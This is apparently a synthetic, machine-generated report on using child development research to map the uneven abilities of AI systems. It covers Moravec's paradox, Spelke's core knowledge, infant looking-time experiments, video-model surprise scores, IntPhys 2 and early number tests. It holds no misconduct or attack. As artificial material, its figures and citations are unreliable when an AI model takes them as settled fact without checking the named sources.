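# Using child development research to map uneven AI abilities, and what the map means for definitions of general intelligence

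## Why child development is used to measure uneven AI abilities

Developmental psychology studies how human abilities emerge between birth and adulthood. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now borrow its experiments because exam-style tests poorly describe systems that do some hard things well and some easy things badly. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) documented a clear case. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions from 30 disciplines, but 49.7% on 388 visual puzzles of kinds that children aged 3 to 12 can solve with little or no language. Adults scored 94.1% on the puzzles, and in a pilot study six-year-olds beat the model by roughly 20%. On the "connect the lines" puzzles, where the solver follows a path by eye, adults got 89.5% right and Gemini 3 Pro 13.2%.

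Individual scores like these go out of date within months, but the unevenness has persisted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's September 2026 model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), the same model matched people on two-dimensional spatial reasoning. But in *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-6 Astra photographs of scenes with mirrors and glass and asked questions such as how many objects were physically present and how many were reflections. The model got every question about a scene right in 3.38% of cases, while five people averaged 95.98%. Lu and colleagues tested no children, so their result cannot place the model below any particular age.

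### Capability profiles and the word "jagged"

A capability profile lists a system's scores on separate abilities instead of averaging them, which can hide large differences. In *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), a test of vision-language models (systems that take images and text and answer in text), accuracy on counting ranged from only 4.6% to 27.5% even as overall accuracy rose. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities but trailed Qwen 3.8 Max on colour perception.

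A profile of abilities is jagged when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is very different from people's. The roboticist Hans Moravec described such a pattern before it was called jagged. He wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers far more easily than they reach a one-year-old's level in perception and movement. He explained that natural selection has been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people find them effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) uses "Moravec's paradox" more broadly, for any task that people find easy and machines hard, or the reverse. Moravec's original version still has some support. In October 2026, ten frontier models attempted 157 tasks in the experiments for *Are Frontier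 VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026). All ten failed the same fifteen tasks, eight of which were sitting tasks.

The term "jagged" came from a 2023 study of office work, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4. The consultants did better with the model on one set of tasks and worse on another task that looked about as hard, a pattern the study called a "jagged technological frontier." In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains why this is a problem for anyone who tests AI. People who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, so a well-chosen test can be used to infer many abilities it doesn't measure, but that inference is unsafe with current AI systems.

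A model's abilities are jagged only relative to people's. Luo and colleagues concede in a footnote that Moravec's paradox takes human intelligence as its standard. If the list of abilities were based on what a pocket calculator does well, the human profile would be the odd one. People's abilities are uneven too, and not all in the same way. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, draw on published results for adults who watched short films of moving triangles. Typical adults read more intention than high-functioning autistic adults did into triangles that seemed to coax or mock each other, but the two groups' results matched when one triangle merely chased the other. Anyone who calls a model jagged therefore has to name a human baseline, meaning the scores of a specific group of people, defined by age or expertise, to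 compare it with.

### What developmental psychology offers

Babies cannot follow instructions or explain an answer, so experimenters built tests on things babies do anyway, such as looking, reaching and crawling. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes an early example, Eleanor Gibson's "visual cliff". Gibson placed a raised platform between two textured surfaces, one a small step down and the other far below, and covered both with glass so that infants could not fall or feel the difference. Crawling infants typically refused to cross the deep side, even when a parent called to them from beyond it. For younger infants, the usual measure is looking time. In the violation-of-expectation method, an experimenter shows infants an event that should be impossible and a similar one that is possible. If they look longer at the impossible event, the experimenter infers what they had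 expected.

AI researchers need tests without language for nearly the opposite reason, which is that models are so fluent that they may be able to work out an answer from the question's wording alone. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models could score 42.9% on MMMU, a test built around images, without seeing any images. Yet much of the AI research that borrows from psychology still relies on language. Researchers usually test children's grasp of other people's beliefs with picture books, but the vast majority of such tests for language models use only text, according to *LEVANTE-bench*, a June 2026 comparison of vision-language models with children.

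Child research also records the ages at which children succeed at different tasks, which gives an order of difficulty that does not depend on what adults find hard. In an example from Luo and colleagues, children can master level-2 perspective-taking, which means working out how a scene looks from somebody else's position, as early as 36 months. They typically understand intentions in the fuller sense no earlier than six or seven years. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, came near human performance on the later ability but failed badly on the earlier one. Benchmark scores alone would not show that this reverses the usual human order.

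Psychologists also use controls to separate competence, the ability itself, from performance, what a subject does on the day of the test. Without controls, a subject may pass by using a shortcut instead of the ability being tested. Research on how toddlers find their way shows how carefully psychologists rule out shortcuts. Spelke and Linda Hermer disoriented 18-month-olds in a rectangular room and watched where they searched for a hidden object. The toddlers relied on the distances and directions of the walls and ignored a brightly coloured wall, though they used such landmarks when they were not disoriented. Sang Ah Lee and colleagues then papered the walls with dots whose size and spacing created an illusion of depth. Children reoriented themselves in a square room that the dots made look slightly rectangular, but failed in a slightly rectangular room that the dots made look square. Since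 the same pattern produced both success and failure, the children could not have been using it as a mere landmark.

Many AI tests have let systems succeed through shortcuts that nobody ruled out in time. In The Yale Review, Mitchell describes a neural network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often contained a ruler. Researchers who work with babies and animals spend years learning to design experiments that prevent this kind of error, and Mitchell complains that AI researchers generally haven't taken up the habit.

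### Core knowledge, its rivals and its critics

Spelke's list of early abilities is the most influential. She proposes six "core knowledge" systems, which emerge early and each represent a particular kind of thing.

| System | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Places | How far away places are from one another, and in which direction |
| Objects | The solidity and continuous motion of inanimate things |
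| Number | The approximate relative size of sets |
| Geometry | The forms of things, such as the characteristic shapes of plants and animals |
| Agents | The goals, causal powers and efficiency of beings that act |
| Social beings | The experiences that people share when they engage with one another |

In Spelke's account, these systems lie between perception and belief. They work from birth, automatically and without awareness, as perception does, but like beliefs they concern things nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an untouched object or the purpose behind a movement. Other animals share them, they persist into adulthood, and their main use is to help children learn. The evidence is uneven across the six systems. For the place system, studies of rats, mice, toddlers and adults all suggest that they reorient themselves by the shape of their surroundings, and Spelke also draws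 on brain recordings.

Jean Piaget divided development into four stages: sensorimotor, preoperational, concrete operational and formal operational. At the concrete operational stage, a child grasps conservation and understands that spreading out a row of coins doesn't change how many there are. Piaget thought that one general process drives development in every domain. In this process, children fit new experiences into their existing ideas and revise those ideas when the experiences don't fit. Later experiments cast doubt on many of the ages he proposed, and Luo and colleagues note that even theorists sympathetic to Piaget have largely abandoned stages. His broader claim that complex abilities grow out of simpler ones has held up better.

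Later constructivists keep Piaget's emphasis on learning but drop his timetable. They hold that children build their knowledge of objects, number and people from experience, much of it in the first months of life. They often cite faces as an example. Newborns do not distinguish human faces from those of other species, and experience during infancy tunes them to the kinds of face they see around them.

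In commentaries published with Spelke's précis, some critics argue that her list of core systems omits abilities that are just as early, automatic, abstract and widespread among animals. One-month-old infants sort speech sounds into categories, as macaques do; three-month-olds use words to help them group objects; and newborns can tell syllable patterns apart. These critics also argue that the number system is less isolated than a core system should be, since schooling sharpens it. Other critics object to the word "core". They argue that an ability present at birth may still depend partly on experience in the womb, and that much of the evidence comes from infants who have had months to learn. They add that the age at which an ability appears is a poor guide to how much depends on it, since walking matters a great deal but starts at about one year.

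For an assessor, the complaint about borders matters more than the question of innateness, because whether humans are born with a grasp of solid objects does not affect whether a model has one. A profile based only on Spelke's list would omit learning abstract rules and linking words to things. A system trained on language might do both well, so omitting them would make it look worse than it is.

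These accounts lead to different expectations of a system that learns from text and images. If children learn so well because they start with core knowledge, a system without it might reason fluently about complicated matters but fail at simple ones, and more data of the same kind might not help. Luo and colleagues argue for this view. They think the lack of core knowledge explains both Moravec's paradox and why small changes to a problem can make a language model fail, and they propose to fill the gap with synthetic training data. Their evidence is weaker than their argument, because they summarise a benchmark of twelve abilities by writing that models generally do much better on simple abilities than on complex ones, which is the opposite of what would support their view. They then give GPT-4o's failure at perspective-taking as an example. They also allow that a machine might reach robust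 reasoning by a different route from humans, in which case we would learn little about what a machine needs from a theory of how children start.

Piaget's account suggests a smoother profile. If one general process drives every domain, abilities of the same stage should arrive more or less together, and a system capable of formal reasoning should already have mastered conservation. A markedly uneven profile would count against applying his stages to machines, unless it could be explained by their missing the first stage, in which infants learn by acting on things. A constructivist would expect models to be strong where text and still pictures contain the relevant regularities, weak where infants learn by handling things and moving about, and better once the training data change. All of these accounts can explain a single failure. They differ more over what should fix it, so measuring the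 profile across several generations of models is more informative than measuring it once.

### Choosing the abilities

An assessor can take the list of abilities from the theory of core knowledge, from tests of adults, or from an existing set of children's tests.

A core-knowledge list includes abilities so basic that tests for adults leave them out, such as understanding that objects continue to exist when hidden. Researchers already have experiments that test these abilities without language. However, they disagree about the list's boundaries, and it doesn't cover memory, language or general knowledge.

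A psychometric list of abilities starts from adults. Psychologists give many tests to many people and treat tests whose scores rise and fall together as measures of one ability. The ten-domain definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) uses such a list. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026) uses a similar one to assess six Google and OpenAI systems on eight dimensions. Five of the six scored highest on semantic memory, roughly the store of facts and meanings. In planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on a logarithmic scale, and the next system scored 2.37. Psychometric lists suit questions about work and cover far more of what adults do than lists based on child development. But their groupings rest on correlations among people. If a machine's skill at one task does not predict its skill at related tasks, a score for "planning"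 may describe only the planning tasks in the test. Human tests are also designed for test-takers who have not memorised large parts of the internet, as Mitchell points out.

An existing set of children's tests lets researchers compare a model's scores with children's scores, ideally on the same items. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six visual abilities that six- and seven-year-olds already have. The children averaged 95.32 and GPT-5 scored 67.33. Access is a common obstacle to such comparisons. *LEVANTE-bench* reports that problems with data and test materials limit direct comparison between models and children on the NIH Baby Toolbox, a broad set of measures for early childhood.

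Giving AI systems a test battery designed for children also makes it tempting to reduce their uneven abilities to a single age. Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence*, set out to measure an AI system's "cognitive age". They used norms for five- and six-year-olds to choose eight tasks, such as packing a suitcase and tidying a desk, and tested four models on them in a simulated home. The models, all old by now, did well at choosing gifts and badly at tasks that required spatial skill or a sequence of actions, so one age could hardly describe both results. Zhang and colleagues met the same difficulty in August 2026 with nine newer models on two tests of understanding other minds. No model most resembled typical adults on both tests, and the only one that did on the first resembled a different group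 on the second. The researchers declined to estimate a developmental age for any model.

Child development research can help measure AI abilities without comparing models to children. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) used the principles that psychologists use to analyse children's counting, such as giving each item exactly one number, to break a model's wrong count into separate kinds of error. They used the principles to decide what to measure, and they state that they are not treating the models as children.

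Spelke's list is the best starting checklist for finding gaps among basic abilities, and it can be extended with the abilities her critics name. Test items should come from a children's battery wherever the materials and scores are publicly available. Testing a claim that a system matches adults in general requires a list of adult abilities.

### Choosing the experiments

Each ability on the list then needs an experiment, and most of the classic ones will not do. A suitable experiment meets four conditions:

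- Independent laboratories have replicated the result, preferably with more than one measure, such as both looking and reaching.
- Published studies give the age at which children succeed on that version of the task, and describe the children.
- The design includes a control on which a cheap strategy would fail.
- Researchers can adapt it for a machine without changing what it measures. The new version must keep the information that the ability works on, and must not add a heavy auxiliary task demand, which is something a test requires besides the ability in question, such as following an answer format.

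The last condition eliminates some famous experiments. The toddlers' reorientation task has support from several species, an associated age and an ingenious control. But Spelke reports that the system for representing places is active only when people and animals plan and carry out their own movements, not when someone else moves them. A set of pictures of a rectangular room would therefore test something else. The visual cliff has a similar problem because infants judge the drop mainly by optic flow, the shifting of edges across the eye as they crawl, which a photograph lacks. Luo and colleagues nonetheless list the visual cliff among the tasks that researchers have turned into images or video for AI systems. A model could fail a photographic version because it misinterprets the photograph.

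Experiments on objects and number are easier to adapt for AI, because in many of them the infant only watched. The same is true of some tests of how children understand other people.

### What a profile could decide

Much of the public argument about AI is over whether a system has general intelligence. Under a single-threshold definition, a system has it if it scores above a set line on one scale. Uneven abilities are a problem for such a definition because the result may depend on which abilities the scale includes. With a pass mark of 90%, Gemini 3 Pro, as of January 2026, would pass on MMMU but fall about 40 points short on *BabyVision*. Defenders of a threshold can reply that a good scale would include both tests, or that a few odd weaknesses need not matter in a system that can do nearly everything else.

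The first question is what the profiles of current systems show, and the second is whether their unevenness undermines single-threshold definitions of general intelligence. The second depends on evidence about the first, so the report starts with tests of reasoning about physical objects, number, and other people's goals and beliefs, and with checks for false passes and false failures. Comparisons with people come next because they mean little without these tests and checks. They include summary figures such as the jaggedness index, which measures the spread of a model's scores relative to a human baseline. The report then covers whether the gaps last from one model to the next and whether they hold other abilities back, followed by the dispute over definitions and the forecasts and safety policies that depend on those definitions.

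## Testing understanding of physical objects

Object permanence is the knowledge that a thing continues to exist when it is out of sight. Piaget tested it by covering an attractive toy with a cloth. Infants under about nine months did not lift the cloth, although they could make the movements, and he concluded that for them the toy no longer existed. Other psychologists suspected that young infants couldn't combine two actions, removing the cloth and then grasping the toy. To check this, researchers needed a test in which an infant only had to look. The same test suits AI, since a model that only processes video can't move objects.

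### The rotating-screen experiment

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, built their test around a wooden screen hinged to the floor of a display box, which swung back and forth like a drawbridge. They tested 21 infants with an average age of five months and twelve days, in these steps:

1. The infant watched the screen swing through 180 degrees, with nothing behind it, until he or she lost interest. The experimenters' criterion was that looking time over three trials in a row had dropped to half of what it was over the first three. Most infants needed about seven trials.
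2. The experimenters put a bright yellow box behind the screen and let the infant see it for a few seconds.
3. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down.
4. In the impossible event, the screen rose, hid the box and carried on through the full 180 degrees as if the box had gone. It then swung back to reveal the box, intact. A one-way mirror made the trick work by letting the experimenters switch the infant's view to an identical screen with no box behind it.
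5. Each infant saw the two events in alternation, up to three times each, and about half saw the impossible one first. Observers who could not see the display timed how long the infant looked.

The infants looked longer at the impossible event (p = 0.0004). The design is clever because the impossible event repeated the 180-degree swing that had already bored the infants, while the possible event showed a new 120-degree swing. An infant who had forgotten the box should therefore have looked longer at the possible event.

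To test whether infants simply prefer larger swings, Baillargeon and colleagues showed 22 other infants the same two screen movements with the box beside the screen, out of its way. Both movements were now possible, and the infants showed no overall preference. The control does not fully rule out a preference for larger swings, because infants who saw the larger swing first did look longer at it in the first pair of trials.

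To notice the violation, an infant has to know that the hidden box is still there and that one solid object can't pass through another. Success is evidence that the infant knows both, but a failure would not have shown which was missing. Failures on several of the AI tests below are ambiguous in the same way.

### Is it only novelty?

The main objection to looking-time studies is that infants look longer at anything visually new, whether or not it is impossible. In the rotating-screen experiment, novelty should have worked against the result, because the impossible event repeated the 180-degree swing that infants had already seen. But infants who have not finished taking in a sight often prefer it to a new one, so an infant still taking in that swing would look longer at the impossible event just because it was familiar.

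Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, set out to separate these effects. They habituated 36 infants to one of three events (the empty 180-degree swing, the possible event or the impossible event) and then tested every infant on all three, plus an empty 120-degree swing. This let them estimate separately how looking time was affected by a change in the swing, a change in whether a box was present, and impossibility. Both kinds of change affected looking time, but impossibility had no detectable effect (p = 0.92). Twelve of the infants went through the original sequence. They looked at the possible event for 18.7 seconds and at the impossible one for 13.9, the reverse of the 1985 result, although the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, infants who had seen the swing three times were more likely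 to prefer the familiar swing than infants who had seen it seven times, as the objection predicts.

Defenders of the method respond by pointing to controls. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) cites a result from *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987). If a lingering interest in the swing explained the longer looking, the infants who took longest to get bored with it should have shown the strongest effect. But among the 3.5-month-olds, only the fast habituators looked longer at the impossible event. Other experiments skip habituation, so infants have no familiar event to prefer. In one, 4.5-month-olds looked longer when a hand let go of a box in mid-air and the box stayed put, but not when the hand kept hold of it. In another study, a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen without appearing in the screen's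 high window. Infants stopped finding this odd once they had been shown two rabbits, one on each side of the screen. A second rabbit explains why none appeared in the window, but it is hard to see why it would change a response based only on how the window looked.

The broadest evidence comes from *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Infants looked about 25% longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and about 23% longer at visually new events than at familiar ones. The two effects seem to be separate, because different factors changed them. Thorough habituation increased only the response to visual novelty, while age affected only the response to unexpected events, which was smaller in older infants. Tests for publication bias gave mixed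 results, and one correction cut the effect of unexpectedness from 0.29 to 0.17 standard deviations, still above zero. The published studies in the pool all date from 2005 or later, so they support the method more than they support the rotating-screen result itself.

Researchers still disagree about the method. Paulus (2022) thinks infant psychology should abandon it because it relies on too many questionable assumptions, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool. Other measures do not always agree with looking time. In *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects*, 18-month-olds' pupil responses indicated that they expected a hidden object to be there, but 10-month-olds' responses did not. A profile should therefore not present five months as a settled norm for object permanence.

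Looking times also can't supply a score to compare with a model's. Margoni and colleagues stress that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer. If infants look twice as long at one violation as at another, that doesn't mean they find it twice as surprising or hold the expectation twice as firmly. A model's 60% on a test of impossible videos therefore can't be ranked above or below "infant level". AI researchers can borrow the logic of these experiments, and above all their controls.

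### From looking time to a surprise score

A video-prediction model has no gaze to time, so researchers measure how wrong its predictions are. They give it the first few frames of a clip, have it predict what follows, and compare the prediction with what actually follows. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, define surprise at a moment *t* as

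S(t) = ‖ predicted future − actual future ‖₁

The two futures are lists of numbers that describe the coming frames, and the double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the lists. The researchers slide this window along the clip to get a series of scores, and take either the average or the maximum as the clip's surprise. "Surprise" is only a name for this error and doesn't imply any feelings.

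The model passes an item if its surprise is higher for the impossible clip than for the possible one. This is informative only if the clips come in matched versions that look almost alike but have different correct answers. IntPhys, a benchmark that Ronan Riochet and colleagues designed after the infant experiments, uses sets of four. In an example from its successor, a silver ball rolls down a path, either towards a brick or with nothing in its way, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is impossible with the brick there, and suddenly changing course is impossible without it. A model that simply finds straight paths easier to predict will get one pair right and the other wrong, scoring 50%, which is chance. The 1985 experiment controlled for the same kind of bias by placing the box beside the screen.

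Comparing clips within a pair is much easier than judging one clip alone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model is shown a ball going behind a barrier in a plain room and in a busy street.

| Clip (illustrative) | Surprise | Verdict with a cut-off of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain room, possible | 0.20 | Possible (right) |
| Plain room, impossible | 0.30 | Possible (wrong) |
| Busy street, possible | 0.50 | Impossible (wrong) |
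| Busy street, impossible | 0.60 | Impossible (right) |

When the clips are compared in pairs, the model gets both pairs right, because each impossible clip has a score 0.10 higher than its partner's. With a fixed cut-off of 0.40, it gets only two of the four clips right, which is chance level, and no other cut-off gets more than three right. A single cut-off fails because the street is harder to predict than the room whatever the ball does, and that difference is larger than the effect of the violation.

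Real scores behave similarly. On the IntPhys clips about object permanence, Garrido and colleagues' model had an average surprise of 0.57 for impossible clips and 0.56 for possible ones, and scores within each group varied by more than that gap. Using each clip's maximum surprise widened the gap to 0.61 against 0.58, because the maximum reflects the most surprising moment rather than the general difficulty of the scene. They recommend the average for comparing paired clips and the maximum for judging single clips. Readers need to know which scoring method was used to interpret an accuracy figure from such a test.

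### What models learned from watching video

Early work left open whether a network could learn such expectations without being given information about objects. Luis Piloto and colleagues tested their 2022 model, PLATO, on well-known infant concepts by comparing its surprise across paired clips. But PLATO relied on masks that marked the objects in each frame, so its success couldn't show that a system can discover objects for itself. Models that predicted raw pixels had done poorly on IntPhys.

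Garrido and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested V-JEPA, a model that has no such masks. During training, the researchers hide large blocks of ordinary video, and the model learns to predict a summary of what is hidden instead of the exact pixels. It also learns how to summarise, so it can leave out unpredictable details such as the flicker of leaves. The researchers did not train it on the test videos or the test task. Scored on pairs of videos, it was right 98% of the time on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP (also simulated videos) and 62% on InfLevel-lab (real footage). VideoMAEv2, a model that predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks.

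Those untrained networks would be a useful control in other tests too. They have learned nothing about the world, so any score above 50% must come from accidental differences between the clips. They averaged 58.4% on GRASP's items about support, so a score of 60% on those items would be very weak evidence that a model understands support, whereas V-JEPA's 98.1% is convincing.

The results varied by property. A smaller V-JEPA clearly beat the untrained networks on permanence, continuity and constancy of shape, but showed no significant gain on collision or solidity. The 1985 rotating-screen experiment requires an infant to understand solidity as well as permanence, so evidence that V-JEPA has learned object permanence does not imply that it would pass. Some of these failures may also result from the test's design. InfLevel-lab's solidity and gravity items can't be solved without earlier footage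 showing what the objects are like, and V-JEPA's memory of three or four seconds could not hold that footage.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire an understanding of intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. Their evidence is good for permanence and continuity, and it counts against the view that more data of the same kind cannot fill such gaps. But V-JEPA failed on solidity, a central part of Spelke's object system, so the conclusion does not yet cover that whole system. V-JEPA also learns more slowly than it may seem to. A version trained on only 128 hours of distinct video still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property, but it saw those hours repeatedly, for the equivalent of 30 years of viewing.

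### A harder test: IntPhys 2

The 98% score did not hold when the scenes changed. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,416 new clips, made with a video-game engine in matched sets of four, to test permanence, solidity, continuity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure). The scenes look realistic, with shadows and cluttered backgrounds. In many clips the camera turns away and back, and objects stay out of view for longer than in earlier tests. Three people rated each clip after seeing ten examples of normal events. They saw one clip at a time, and a majority vote decided its rating.

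| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The first four systems predict video, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o answered questions about it. Random guessing would score 50%. The comparison favours the models because Bordes and colleagues ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported each one's best result on the main set.

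V-JEPA did worse on the newer test either because what it had learned about object permanence was tied to simple scenes or because the new clips also require something else. Bordes and colleagues suspect that memory is the limit. If an object stays hidden for longer than a model's memory window, the model can't detect that the object has failed to reappear, whatever it has learned about objects. A cautious entry in a capability profile would read "tracks hidden objects over short intervals in simple scenes" and give both scores.

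All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so profiling a late-2026 system requires running the test on that system. The answers to the held-out clips are still private, which keeps them out of training data. GPT-6 Astra's results on *PhysCount* can't substitute for a new run, because telling objects from their reflections is a different ability from knowing that a hidden object still exists.

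### Learning from what children see

V-JEPA learned from internet video, such as cooking tutorials, which differs from what a baby sees every day. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used footage much closer to a child's experience. Their main model, BabyZWM, learned from 868 hours of video, roughly three months of waking life, recorded from the point of view of 34 children aged about five months to five years. They trained another version on 132 hours from a single child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months.

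In training, the model sees one whole frame and only a tenth of another, taken a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. To do that well, it must work out how things look from the first frame and how they move from the visible patches of the second. Aw and colleagues then test the model by changing its input. For example, to find out which parts of a picture belong to one object, they shift a small patch of a cup and see which other pixels the model moves with it. The model isn't trained on these tasks, which is what "zero-shot" means in the paper's title.

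BabyZWM picked out objects about as well as several systems trained on human labels, and it judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy. The single-child version did about as well on most tasks. On a new test of physical reasoning, in which a hand moves one or two objects, BabyZWM scored close to 100% in almost every category. The categories covered whether an object holds together when it moves, what happens to a stack when its top or bottom object moves, and whether a push passes from one object to another.

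This physics test is in some ways easier than a violation-of-expectation test. It has no clips of impossible events. The model is told where the hand ends up, and its prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was, so the model only has to do better than guessing that nothing moved. Aw and colleagues also note that the test leaves out object permanence, which would require memory over many frames. V-JEPA 2 also scored near 100% in almost all categories, but only 57.5% on IntPhys 2. A profile with one row called "intuitive physics" could therefore show near-perfect or near-chance performance for the same model, depending on the test.

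The results from the child's-eye footage strengthen the case that a general learning method can learn a lot from little data. V-JEPA 2 did markedly worse on the physics test when trained on the same footage, so the method matters as well as the data. But the results don't show how infants learn about objects. Looking-time studies suggest that infants have object permanence by five months, and most of this footage comes from later ages. Researchers also disagree about whether watching is enough. The opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) suggests it may not be, and Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that a system may have to handle objects to learn how they interact.

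### Asking a model in words

The companies that sell vision-language models rarely provide the data needed to compute surprise, so researchers question the models instead. Garrido and colleagues showed a model both clips of a pair, told it that exactly one broke the laws of physics, and asked which. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, scored close to chance. Gemini declined to choose in 10 to 15% of cases, for instance by answering that both clips were plausible, and the researchers counted these replies as errors.

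Bordes and colleagues showed models one clip at a time and asked whether it was plausible. The wording of the question made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when it had to answer yes or no than when it had to answer 1 or 0, and Qwen 2.5-VL couldn't follow the 1-or-0 instruction. Gemini's software samples video at one frame per second, so it could completely miss a ball passing through a brick. The researchers stretched the clips to compensate. Most models got worse when given more frames.

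*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) offers a good way to distinguish errors in physical reasoning from errors in visual perception. Five models were shown photographs of wooden block towers and asked increasingly difficult questions: what colour the background was, what colour the blocks were from top to bottom, and whether the tower was stable. GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus could name the colours but judged stability only slightly better than chance, and Claude's advantage over chance was not statistically significant. Since both models could identify the blocks, their difficulty with stability probably wasn't caused by a failure to see them. People were right only 65.6% of the time, so a model scoring 65% would roughly match them on this task but trail them by about 30 points on IntPhys 2.

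The same study shows why an assessor should read the raw answers as well as the averages. When the researchers asked how responsible one block was for keeping the others up, on a scale from 0 to 100, Claude 3 Opus answered 100 every time, and two of the smaller models always answered 50. An average would hide the fact that these models gave the same answer regardless of the blocks.

### When surprise and answers disagree

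Surprise scores and verbal answers can lead to opposite conclusions about the same ability, as similar tests have with infants. At five months, infants look longer when a hidden box seems to vanish, but they don't lift a cloth to find a toy until about nine months. This may be because searching requires planning as well as knowledge, or because looking requires something less than knowledge. Psychologists have argued over this for forty years, and researchers could have the same argument about the two kinds of AI test.

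Answering in words takes more steps than producing a surprise score. The model has to see the event, remember it, understand what "possible" means in the question, and reply in the required format. The last two steps are auxiliary task demands, and the results from Gemini and Qwen suggest that such demands can lower a model's score. A model can also guess an answer from the question's wording, which isn't possible with a surprise score.

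Measuring surprise can also mislead. An object that rolls into view from outside the frame is hard to predict, so the error jumps even though nothing impossible has happened. A model may also fail to predict a vanishing ball only because balls seldom vanish in its training videos. Some would call that an expectation about objects, and others a statistical pattern that will fail in unfamiliar scenes. V-JEPA's drop from 98% to 54% is some evidence for the second view.

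The two measures have also mostly been applied to different systems, which makes it hard to tell whether the difference in scores comes from the measures or the systems. V-JEPA cannot answer questions, and Gemini does not provide a prediction error. Garrido and colleagues came closest to comparing the two measures on one system with Qwen2-VL, whose weights are public. They examined the probability it gave to each of the two clips as well as its answer, in case it had some tendency to choose the right clip that was too weak to determine the answer. The probabilities were often close to even, which makes it less likely that the answer format hid a preference, though these are still probabilities of words and not predictions of video.

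| Result on matched versions | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More surprise at the impossible clips | The model's predictions separate possible from impossible events in scenes of this kind | Whether the system can report the difference or act on it |
| No difference in surprise | Its predictions, with this memory and frame rate, do not separate them | Whether a longer memory would help |
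| Correct answers | The system can detect the violation and report it | Whether it would use the knowledge unprompted |
| Wrong answers | It cannot report the violation when asked in this way | Whether it failed to see, remember, understand or know |

The choice of measure should depend on the claim being tested. Surprise is the better measure for claims about what a network can learn from video, with untrained networks as a control. For claims about what a vision-language model can do for its users, the model's answers matter more, because users will be asking it questions. When both measures are available for one model, the profile should list them in separate rows, since a model may predict something it cannot express in its answers.

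## Testing understanding of number

Children acquire several number abilities, some years apart. A model may have any one of the four abilities below without the others, so a capability profile should give each its own row.

| Ability | Classic test | Children's results |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking one to three objects | Adding or removing a doll behind a screen | Infants look longer at the wrong number at about five months |
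| Comparing large quantities approximately | Arrays of dots | Six-month-olds distinguish 8 from 16 but not 8 from 12 |
| Knowing that the last word of a count gives the total | Give-N task | Children often learn "one" to "four" in order, then the larger numbers together |
| Conservation of number | Spreading out one of two equal rows | Reliable by late childhood, and better when the question is asked more naturally |

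### Tracking one to three objects

Wynn (1992), in *Addition and subtraction by human infants*, showed five-month-olds a puppet stage with Mickey Mouse dolls. Half of the 32 infants in her first experiment saw a screen rise to hide one doll, then a hand put a second doll behind the screen. The other half saw the screen hide two dolls and the hand take one away. The screen then dropped to reveal one doll or two. The experimenter used a hidden trap door to produce the wrong number.

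Both groups saw the same two endings, but the correct ending for one group was incorrect for the other, so a preference for looking at two dolls would have appeared in both groups. Across this experiment and a smaller repeat, infants who had seen an addition looked 1.1 seconds longer at one doll than at two, while those who had seen a subtraction looked 3.1 seconds longer at two. In a third experiment, one plus one ended with either two or three dolls, and infants looked 1.9 seconds longer at three. Wynn concluded that infants can calculate exact results and that humans are born able to do simple arithmetic.

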